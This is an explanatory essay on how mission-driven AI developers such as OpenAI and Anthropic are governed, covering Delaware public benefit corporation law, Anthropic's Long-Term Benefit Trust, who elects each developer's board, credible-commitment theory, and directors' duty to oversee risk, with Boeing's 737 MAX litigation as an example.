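# How AI companies with a public mission are governed, and what makes them credible

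## What is a mission-driven AI company, and who is legally in charge of it?

A mission-driven AI company is an AI developer that has written a public purpose, its mission, into its founding documents and set up its governance to protect that purpose from commercial pressure. No law defines the phrase, and people mostly use it for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI systems that are generally smarter than humans) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

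Both firms also sell products, and both have raised more money than donations would be likely to provide. Investors valued OpenAI at around $500 billion in late 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Anthropic closed its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in all. The buyers presumably want a return. How well the mission holds up alongside that aim depends a good deal on who has the legal power to choose and dismiss the company's leaders, and who can go to court if those leaders neglect the mission.

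### The ordinary chain of control

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which has legal authority over the company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Directors owe fiduciary duties, meaning they must act loyally (for the company and its shareholders, not themselves) and carefully (on adequate information).

Shareholders can sue directors who breach these duties, often through a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the general rule on derivative suits sets no minimum shareholding, according to Open Casebook, a library of law school teaching texts. But these suits are hard to win because, under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts seldom overturn a decision that informed, disinterested directors made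 in good faith.

Alphabet, which owns Google and with it the AI developer Google DeepMind, formally follows the ordinary pattern. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that calls shareholders to the annual vote, lists ten directors for election on 5 June 2026. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require each director to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting.

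A company can separate voting power from ownership, though, by issuing several share classes, which are categories of stock with their own voting and economic rights. One group can then hold the votes while another receives most of the profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. So did 41% of all companies that listed that year, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. The founders usually keep the class with the extra votes, so one or two people quite often elect the board of a technology company.

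### Why a developer might want a different chain

Anthropic argued against the ordinary arrangement when it announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that now elects most of its board. It pointed out that only shareholders can elect directors, remove them or sue them, and that companies often pay directors in shares. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether directors may put other people's interests ahead of shareholders'. Anthropic set that dispute aside because, it argued, every mechanism of accountability pushes directors towards shareholders' financial interests, whatever the law might permit.

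That matters mainly because a company's decisions also affect people who don't deal with it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain or walk away from bad terms, but someone who lives downwind of a factory has no contract with it and nothing to bargain with. Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Anthropic expects those of AI to be larger than any before, ranging from great gains in health and safety to economic disruption, national security risks and threats to humanity as a whole. A board that answers only to shareholders will serve outsiders worse as more of the consequences fall on them.

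This is a company's argument for its own design, and an obvious objection is that governments already deal with externalities, for example by taxing pollution and supervising banks. If AI endangers outsiders, the natural remedy is public law, and changing who votes for a company's board looks like a weak substitute. Anthropic's answer was that AI was moving faster than the laws and norms that restrain other dangerous industries. That supports private governance as a stopgap, but not obviously as a permanent arrangement.

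Anthropic holds that profit and public benefit are compatible in most day-to-day decisions, partly because its safety research depends on building leading models, which takes commercial success. It expected its Long-Term Benefit Trust to matter in rare cases with extreme stakes, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks when being first to market might be more profitable.

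OpenAI first tried to do without investors' money, but concluded that building artificial general intelligence would take far more resources than its founders had imagined. Both companies therefore needed shareholders, but wanted to limit what shareholders can make them do. American law offers three legal forms for this, and the two companies have combined them in different ways.

### The charitable nonprofit

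A charitable nonprofit has no owners. It must use its assets for a charitable purpose and may not distribute profit. Its directors owe their duty to that purpose, with no investors' returns to weigh against it. A nonprofit may still own a business, even a very large one, and spend the earnings on its mission.

Because a charity has no owners who could sue, the state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, is the main enforcer of its purpose. The attorney general can investigate a charity and take it to court to make sure its assets are used for that purpose. A member of the public who thinks a charity has strayed from its purpose can complain to the attorney general but generally cannot sue.

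The most prominent test of this kind of enforcement in the AI industry has been OpenAI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI first planned to leave its charitable obligations to a large foundation and operate as a typical for-profit company. Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, intervened, and their lawyers argued that the business itself had to keep the public mission. OpenAI changed its plan, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) confirms on OpenAI's behalf that the company made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the two offices.

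So an attorney general can influence even a company of this size, but it took an unusual effort. Jennings hired a Manhattan law firm and a firm of financial analysts to support the state's own team. A spokesman said that Delaware does not often intervene at this level, and that when it does, it is usually over the business activities of nonprofit hospitals. An office like that will probably notice when a famous charity wants to restructure itself, but it seems much less likely to notice, or to litigate, a decision about one product.

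### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against other considerations. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware PBCs. The rules for PBCs are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. The text below is as of August 2026.

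A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. The benefit can be any positive effect, or any reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Otherwise a PBC is an ordinary Delaware company, and its shareholders elect the board unless the charter provides differently. A charity may own shares in a PBC, but section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with one, which prevents one quick way of turning charitable assets into corporate ones.

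Section 365 requires the board to manage the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. It does not rank these interests or give a method for weighing them. As The Philadelphia Inquirer says, a PBC is free of the usual obligation to put enriching investors first, but its directors must still take investors' interests into account.

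The same section gives directors a good deal of protection. They owe no duty to people just because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. When a decision involves the balance, directors satisfy their fiduciary duties if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is about as forgiving as the business judgment rule.

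Delaware law also protects directors in two other ways. First, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over the balance, so a director whose shares would jump in value on the release of a new model still counts as disinterested. Second, when a director without a conflict fails to balance, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware allows a charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but never for disloyalty or bad faith. Under a charter with such a clause, directors who balance badly will usually pay no damages.

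Section 366 requires a PBC to give its shareholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the board's standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board therefore assesses the company against objectives and standards it chose itself. A charter or bylaws may require more frequent statements, publication, or outside certification, but the law does not, so a PBC can comply by reporting only to its shareholders.

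Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. The general rule for derivative suits has no such minimum, so the balancing duty, which distinguishes a PBC from other companies, is harder to enforce than the duties they have in common.

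For companies as valuable as these, listing on a stock exchange greatly lowers the stake a shareholder needs in order to sue. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a 2% stake cost about $19 billion. Since the company listed, a stake of $2 million has been enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. Many funds and some individuals hold that much. An advocacy group with the money could buy enough shares to qualify, but to bring a derivative suit it would need to have held stock at the time of the decision it was challenging. At OpenAI's valuation in late 2025, a 2% stake cost around $10 billion. Microsoft, with about 27% of the business, and the nonprofit, with roughly a quarter, easily exceeded that threshold, but probably few others did.

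Even with a lower threshold for suing, shareholders may not want to sue. Only they have the right, and the public benefit competes with their own returns. Some investors do care about safety, and some might come to see recklessness as a threat to the value of their shares, but it would be optimistic to rely on them to sue on the public's behalf.

### An example: release now, or test for longer?

Suppose a PBC has finished a new model that has passed the company's usual tests. The sales team expects it to bring in $1 billion a quarter. The safety team has seen hints that the model could help people break into hospital computer systems, and wants three more months to find out. A rival will launch a similar model within weeks.

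Suppose the board delays and a shareholder complains that the directors have wasted $1 billion. Directors of an ordinary company would probably survive the complaint too, but they would have to justify the delay as serving shareholders' long-run interest, for example by avoiding lawsuits or protecting the company's reputation. Most of what the PBC form adds is the directors' freedom to say openly that they waited to protect strangers and that they expect shareholders to be worse off for it.

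Now suppose the board releases the model. The directors read the safety team's memo, hear the sales forecast, discuss whom the model would help and whom it might hurt, and vote to launch. Two months later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital. The hospital may have a claim against the company under other laws, but it cannot sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, because they owed it no duty to balance those interests. Shareholders with a large enough stake could sue but would probably lose, because the directors informed themselves, none of them had a conflict of interest, and a sensible person could have voted as they did.

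Breaking the rule takes a more blatant failure. A board that never asked for the test results would have trouble showing that its decision was informed. A director who owned part of a customer waiting for the model might well have a conflict of interest. And if the minutes showed that the directors refused on principle to consider anyone but shareholders, the board would have failed to balance the interests at all. The law therefore requires the board to consider all the interests and decide honestly, but allows either decision. The next statement to shareholders might be nearly two years away.

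When Anthropic explained why it wanted more than PBC status, it conceded that the form allows directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public or give them a reason to do the weighing well. In a close case, the outcome will depend on the directors' own preferences, which probably won't differ much from those of whoever can replace them. The power to elect the board therefore matters more than any wording about balancing interests.

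### The purpose trust

In a typical family trust, trustees hold property for particular people, such as somebody's grandchildren, and those people can sue if the trustees misuse it. In a purpose trust, the trustees hold property to achieve a stated purpose, and there are no such beneficiaries. Delaware permits purpose trusts under section 3556 of its law on trusts.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes Anthropic's trust from the perspective of outside lawyers who helped draft it. The trustees hold a special class of Anthropic stock that has almost no financial value but carries the power to elect directors. They must use their powers to see that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of those it affects. They do not run the company, but hold the position a controlling shareholder ordinarily would, without the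 financial stake.

The trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to take the trustees to court. The trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of its shareholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. It doesn't give the right to humanity, which the structure exists to benefit, and it is hard to see how it could.

Morley and colleagues present these rights as part of the trustees' accountability, and some accountability seems necessary, since the trustees choose their own successors. But it is awkward that the company and its investors are the ones who can sue, because the trust exists to hold the company to its mission when that conflicts with profit. They have a much stronger motive to act against trustees who obstruct a profitable plan than against trustees who neglect their duties.

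### Trust, credibility and legitimacy

Companies adopt these forms partly to gain trust, credibility and legitimacy with staff, customers, governments and the public. Trust is the willingness to depend on someone whose conduct one cannot fully check. ("The Trust", capitalized, means Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.) Credibility is how much reason others have to believe that a company will do what it says. Legitimacy is justified acceptance that a body is entitled to make its decisions.

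People can trust a company without much evidence that it is credible. Very few of the more than 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 can have looked into who appoints OpenAI's directors, but they relied on the product anyway. Someone who has read the Delaware statute carefully might find a particular company promise believable and still prefer not to depend on it for anything important.

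Credibility can also exist without legitimacy. Suppose five trustees have the power to stop a dangerous model, no one can override them, and they have always used that power when they should, so everyone believes they would do it again. People in other countries, whom the decision would affect just as much, could still ask who chose these five and why their judgement should bind everyone else. The trustees could not answer by pointing to their record.

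Few people would dispute the right of the Delaware and California attorneys general to question OpenAI about its mission, because voters elect them and the law makes them responsible for overseeing charities. But their offices may lack the staff or technical knowledge to catch a breach, and someone who fully accepts their authority could still doubt that they will ever use it.

### Who elects the board

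OpenAI's business sits under a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which describes itself as a charity that maintains control of the business, OpenAI Group PBC. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that followed the restructuring, points out that only the Foundation can appoint the business's directors, but it is not the only party that can remove them. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, adds that almost the same people sit on both boards, though they owe different duties on each.

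At Anthropic, the Trust elects a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, one share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on the remaining directors. Lichtenberg reports from the same filing that people who bought stock in the offering will generally be unable to change the result of any election.

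The AI developer xAI now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes in May 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The company went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Musk elects a majority of the board through a special class of stock, Class B, and the rest through his majority of all votes combined. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive. A letter from overseers of investment funds, quoted in Fortune (2026), concludes that Musk would have to vote for his own removal.

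Anthropic and SpaceX are both "controlled companies" under Nasdaq rules, which allows them to do without a majority of independent directors. In both, a special class of stock elects most of the board, and public shareholders cannot outvote it. At SpaceX that stock belongs to a founder with an enormous financial interest in the company, while at Anthropic it belongs to trustees who are supposed to have none. Outside investors alone cannot decide a board election at any of the five developers below.

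| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a charitable nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Listed PBC with a purpose trust as special shareholder | The Trust elects a majority; the co-founders' share has 50.1% of the votes on the rest |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Alphabet's Class A and Class B shareholders; the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes |
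| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Shareholders; the founder Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company | Elon Musk, through Class B stock and a majority of all votes |

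## What makes a promise to serve humanity believable?

A company's promise to serve humanity is hard to check, and most of the people it should protect have no dealings with the company and no way to punish it for breaking its word. Social scientists studied similar problems long before AI companies existed, asking why people give money to charities they cannot inspect and why anyone would lend to a king who controls the courts. Their answers depend mostly on what someone stands to gain or lose by keeping a promise, and less on that person's character.

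### Why a ban on distributing profit might earn trust

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out the best-known economic explanation of nonprofits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Buyers sometimes cannot judge the quality of a service, even afterwards. Someone who pays a nursing home to look after a confused parent, for example, sees very little of the care. A seller with owners can cut corners and pass the savings on to them, and the buyer may never find out. Hansmann called this contract failure. A nonprofit may not distribute its profit, so its managers have less to gain from cheating. This gives the buyer a reason to prefer a nonprofit that doesn't depend on its managers being unusually good. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) still describes this as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

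AI products fit the theory only in part. A user can more or less tell whether a chatbot's answer was helpful, but not whether the company properly tested if the model could help someone make a weapon. The user might not pay extra for that testing anyway, since the danger falls mainly on strangers. Donations to famine relief fit the theory better, because the donor pays for something that other people receive. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an early critique of Hansmann in the Michigan Law Review, argues that contract failure helps to explain nonprofits that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. If that is right, the theory gave OpenAI's early donors a better reason for confidence than it gives ChatGPT's subscribers.

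A more recent critique, *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It rejects Hansmann's central comparison between what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. That comparison is open to doubt, because a manager with little to gain may also have little to lose, and a ban on distributing profit does not remove the desire for a high salary, a bigger organisation or the fame of building a technology first.

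Outside investors weaken the argument further. The OpenAI Foundation is still barred from distributing profit, but the business beneath it can do so, and other shareholders own roughly three quarters of that business. Those shareholders would gain if the business earned more by skimping on safety testing. Hansmann's reason for trust therefore no longer applies to the company that makes the product. At most, it applies to the people who appoint that company's directors, provided that they hold no shares in it and really have control. Even then, the value of the Foundation's own stake depends on how well the business does. The Foundation must spend any gain on its mission, but its directors could easily come to see sacrificing profit as sacrificing the mission too.

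### Commitment, and why sincerity is not enough

A founder who wants people to believe a promise can try to make it impossible to break, or arrange to lose something by breaking it. Economists call this a credible commitment. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described such tactics as "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 wants to convince the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to take his word for it, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then see that paying a higher price would leave the buyer worse off than not buying. But Schelling pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A commitment therefore holds only if whoever can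 release the person who made it refuses to do so.

Schelling also noticed that textbooks list "the right to be sued" among the privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they had no remedy when it broke its word. A public benefit corporation roughly lacks this right in its dealings with the public, who cannot sue its directors over how they balance competing interests.

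A promise also needs terms that someone can check. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. It had not worked out what each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. Schelling judged that the announcement lacked plausibility for this reason. A promise to develop AI "responsibly" has the same defect. A promise to publish the results of a named test before each release is much easier to check, although a company can pass the test and still be careless in other ways.

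Reputation can make people keep their promises without any of these devices, since a borrower who will need another loan has reason to repay this one. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, use the history of English royal borrowing to show when reputation fails. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded a renewal. He demanded further renewals in later years without paying interest. The Crown eventually cut the rate to 8% and did not repay the loan until 1628. North and Weingast argue that rulers tended to break such agreements under the strain of war, because a king who may not survive cares much less about whether anyone will lend to him in ten years.

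After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans. Parliament could also audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. The government wanted the money for a war with France, and North and Weingast attribute people's willingness to lend it to the new limits on the Crown.

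Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, revises this account by arguing that whether giving more parties a veto makes a government more credible depends on the structure of partisan interests in the society. Parliament represented wealthy people, who had their own reasons to want the Crown to repay its debts. Most of the people whom AI might harm have no such representatives in a company's governance. Giving investors a veto makes the company's promises to them more believable, but may do nothing for its promises to anyone else.

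Even a sincere founder may break the promise. *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson's (2009) Nobel lecture, starts from the observation that people have limited foresight, so every complex contract is incomplete. Partners can work together well under such a contract until something unexpected happens and the stakes are high, when one of them may abandon the spirit of the deal. A mission statement is like a very incomplete contract. "Benefit all of humanity" does not settle whether to release a slightly risky model before a rival releases a worse one. A sincere founder may reason that the company can do no good if it goes bankrupt, or that any delay would hand the lead to someone less careful. The founder may be right, but people outside the company cannot easily tell an honest change of mind from an excuse. The founder may also have left by the time the decision comes up.

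### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how large stakes defeat a promise that smaller ones did not. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a company has promised to test each model for three months before release. Breaking the promise would gain it *G*. Outsiders would detect the breach with probability *p*, and detection would then cost the company *L* in fines, lost customers and so on. A company that cares only about its own expected profit keeps the promise if

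*pL* ≥ *G*

Suppose a company would gain *G* = $1 billion by breaking its promise, but would lose *L* = $4 billion with probability *p* = 0.5. The expected loss, *pL*, is $2 billion, which exceeds the gain, so the company keeps its promise. It might do so for years and earn a reputation for reliability. Then it develops a much more valuable model, and *G* rises to $10 billion. The expected loss is still $2 billion, so the company breaks the promise, although nobody's character has changed. Its record was evidence only that it would keep the promise when the gain from breaking it was no more than $2 billion.

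| Situation | *G* ($bn) | *p* | *L* ($bn) | *pL* ($bn) | Does self-interest favour keeping the promise? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Very valuable model | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | No |
| Same, with certain detection | 10 | 1 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Same, with a larger penalty | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | Yes, just |
| Same, with better detection and a larger penalty | 10 | 0.8 | 15 | 12 | Yes |

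Sincerity helps, up to a point. If the founder's conscience adds a cost of $3 billion, *M*, to breaking the promise, the condition becomes *pL* + *M* ≥ *G*. The promise now holds against any temptation up to $5 billion, but not against one of $10 billion. Outsiders cannot observe *M* directly either, and an insincere founder would also claim that it is large.

The example can also include North and Weingast's point about survival. Penalties usually arrive later than gains, so we can multiply *L* by a factor *d* for how much the company cares about the future. If the company is running out of money and *d* falls to 0.4, the expected loss in the first case shrinks from $2 billion to $0.8 billion. The company then breaks its promise for a gain of only $1 billion.

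One remedy is to raise *p* through disclosure, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside the company, as Anthropic and OpenAI both began to do in 2026. But in the example, even certain detection (*p* = 1) leaves an expected loss of $4 billion against a gain of $10 billion, so disclosure would fail without a heavier penalty.

Another is to raise *L*. Fines can do this, and so can the prospect that staff will resign. A company can also put something of its own at risk, which economists call posting a hostage (Williamson 1983, *Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange*). *L* is also limited, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and it includes only the losses that fall on the company. If a careless release would do $50 billion of damage to strangers, that damage adds to *L* only if a court, a regulator or an angry public makes the company bear some of the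 cost.

The remaining remedy is to give the decision to someone who does not share in the gain. For a trustee without shares, *G* in money stays close to zero however valuable the model becomes. This makes it the most attractive of the three remedies when the stakes are enormous, and it is the part of Hansmann's argument that still applies once a company has investors. But such a trustee may also lose nothing by allowing a breach, and so needs another reason to take care over the decision, such as a legal duty, a reputation for independence or concern about the outcome.

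### Trust and legitimacy involve more than incentives

If the penalties for breaking a promise were always large enough, people could rely on a company without trusting it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argue in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that trust requires a willingness to be vulnerable. An employee may cooperate with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. That takes no trust, because the employee faces little risk. No AI company faces penalties that reliable, so relying on one still requires some trust.

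Mayer and colleagues argue that people judge how trustworthy someone is by three qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. Their model is about trust between individuals, so applying it to companies stretches it somewhat.

Ability is competence in a particular domain. Hundreds of millions of people trust OpenAI's ability to build a useful chatbot, but this is weak evidence that the company could contain a dangerous model. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks might count as a sign of benevolence, because delay is expensive, though a company could also delay to protect its own reputation. Integrity means sticking to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether actions match words.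 OpenAI's original plan to turn its business into a typical for-profit company gave critics a reason to doubt its integrity. OpenAI later changed the plan, but two attorneys general had been pressing for this, so the change did less to restore confidence in its integrity than a voluntary one would have.

A company can have one of these three qualities without the others. A well-meaning company that does not understand its own models could still do great harm, and a highly competent one may not particularly care about the public. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, so the same evidence will satisfy some and not others.

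Some evidence suggests that changing a procedure can change trust. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system increased their trust in top management. Employees' perceptions of management's ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the link. But employees experience an appraisal system directly, and most people will never see an AI company's governance at work, so the effect on public trust could be much smaller.

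People can also accept a company's right to decide for different reasons. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a software firm accepts Anthropic because Claude saves it money. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what an organisation is or does, as when someone accepts OpenAI because a charity controls it. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity, when an arrangement makes such obvious sense that people hardly question it. Alphabet has much of this third form, since few people wonder why shareholders elect its board. Anthropic's purpose trust has much less, and the company has had to explain it at length.

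*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote, adds compliance with law and regulation as a fourth basis of legitimacy. It defines legitimacy as perceived appropriateness, which is weaker than acceptance with good reason. A company could gain legitimacy in this sense through skilful publicity.

The review also recounts an older distinction between critics who say an organisation has failed at its purpose and those who object to the purpose itself. Governance can help with the first kind of complaint, such as that OpenAI has neglected its mission. It helps much less with the objection that no private company should be building artificial general intelligence, however well its board behaves.

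### Five tests for a structure

The theory of commitment suggests five things to look for in a structure meant to protect a mission. England after 1688 had a rough counterpart to each.

| Test | Question | England after 1688 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Can someone other than the company's managers stop a decision? | Parliament could veto spending |
| Information | Do those people learn enough, and early enough, to use their power? | Parliament could audit how the government had spent its funds |
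| Independence | Can they refuse without losing money or their positions? | The Crown could no longer dismiss judges at will |
| Enforcement by outsiders | Can anyone outside the structure act if they neglect their duty? | Investors could turn to common law courts that the Crown did not control |
| Resistance to being rewritten | Who has to agree before the company can change the arrangement? | The Crown could no longer make law alone |

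Failing one test badly can make passing the others worthless. A board with full power to stop a release cannot use that power if managers report the test results only after the launch. Trustees who know everything may still keep quiet if the chief executive can have them replaced. If managers alone can rewrite the rules, the structure will probably last only until the gain from breaking the promise becomes large, which is when people most need it. North and Weingast make the same point about rulers, arguing that the same rule has quite different effects depending on whether the sovereign can easily revise it.

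Credibility also depends on which outsiders can enforce the arrangement. The public has more reason to be reassured by the attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's charity than by the company and shareholders who can sue Anthropic's trustees.

### Can a commitment be too rigid?

A promise that nobody can change may lock in a mistake. Suppose a company had bound itself in 2024 never to release a model that scored above 80% on a certain biology exam, and researchers later found that the exam was a poor guide to dangerous skills. The company would have to withhold harmless models, and it might be spending its safety budget on the wrong problem. Schelling warned that commitments can leave both sides in positions from which neither can retreat, and Williamson's lecture treats adaptation as the main purpose of economic organisation. This objection to binding promises is probably stronger for AI than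 it was for royal debt, because nobody knows what safe development will require in five years, whereas it was always clear what repaying a loan meant.

In North and Weingast's history of the settlement of 1688, the government could still change policy and act in a crisis, but the Crown could no longer change its agreements alone. An AI company could likewise keep its safety rules open to revision but require a public explanation and the consent of people who do not profit from the change. This would protect against self-serving revisions while leaving room to correct honest errors, as long as the people who must consent are independent of those who ask.

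Consent takes time, however, and a company may have only days to respond to a new danger. It could reserve the right to tighten its rules immediately and require consent only to loosen them. That would work in many emergencies, but not when withholding a new model is itself dangerous, for example when hospitals need it to find flaws in their software before criminals do.

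## What must a board know and be able to do to oversee AI risk?

Most directors work part-time and get their information from the executives they are supposed to supervise. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that these executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. OpenAI's directors complained of a lack of candour when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The problem is much older than AI, and court records from other industries describe it in more detail.

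### What Boeing's directors did not know

Boeing's 737 MAX tended to pitch up because of where its engines sat, so the company added software that pushed the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor prone to false readings. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing everyone on board. Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, and the judge's opinion, *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), sets out their claims at length. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

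According to the complaint, Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none of their charters mentioned airplane safety. An internal safety review board heard engineers' concerns, but it had no way to report to the directors. Three people who attended the 2011 meeting that approved the 737 MAX said that no director asked whether larger engines would affect safety. After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took a week to email the board, and then assured it that the planes were safe. The American aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing's analysis matched this estimate, but management did not explain the danger to the board.

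Boeing's directors had the authority to act all along. They dismissed Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, in December 2019, nine months after the second 737 MAX crash. Muilenburg eventually acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the fleet soon after the first crash.

### The duty to monitor

Under a rule from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case, directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee risk. Shareholders must show either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any system for reporting risks to the board, or that they had a system and consciously ignored it. Either way, the directors must have known they were neglecting their duty. Judges have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

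The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims somewhat easier to bring. Blue Bell, one of America's largest ice cream makers, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people, according to Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to the ruling. A lower court dismissed the shareholders' suit, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it.

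Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations, but they chose whether to mention food safety. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough for a risk that was "essential and mission critical", according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The directors also could not rely on the company's nominal compliance with food regulations, because a company can pass inspections without its board hearing anything about safety. Zurn found the allegations against Boeing's board "remarkably similar" and allowed that claim to proceed too. The table pairs each failing with a possible counterpart at an AI developer.

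| What the board lacked | Boeing, as alleged | Possible counterpart at an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A committee responsible for safety | The Audit Committee dealt mainly with financial risk | A committee whose charter covers dangerous capabilities, security and misuse |
| Regular discussion of safety | The Audit Committee gave the first crash parts of five-minute slots | Time for safety at every meeting and before each major release |
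| Reports that management had to send | The chief executive chose when to write and what to include | Test results on fixed dates, and a report after every serious incident |
| A route for staff concerns | Complaints about the factory got no further than senior management | A safety team that can contact directors without the chief executive's permission |
| News of warning signs | Directors did not hear that a slow response by pilots could be catastrophic | Failed tests, near misses and disagreements among evaluators |

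It is still hard for shareholders to hold directors liable for poor oversight. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) judged that *Marchand* did not fundamentally change the law. A court will not infer bad oversight from a terrible outcome alone, and shareholders must allege specific facts before their case can go to trial. Directors need only make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable reporting system and monitor what comes through it. If they do, they can escape liability even when they judge the reports badly.

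Boeing's directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. This is a large sum for such a case, but only about 1% of the crashes' cost to Boeing, which the company estimated in 2020 at $22.5 billion or more. The prospect of a suit can still change behaviour. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises boards to document their safety work, because shareholders can demand to see company records. That gives directors a reason to put safety on the agenda, but also to produce paperwork for its own sake.

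A court would probably treat the risk of catastrophic misuse as mission-critical for a company whose main product is a powerful AI model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about any company that runs increasingly on AI agents but has no system for bringing the agents' risks to the board. But laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) are new, whereas regulators had long supervised food and aircraft safety. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the European Union's code of practice. A court could measure a board's attention to risk against rules like these.

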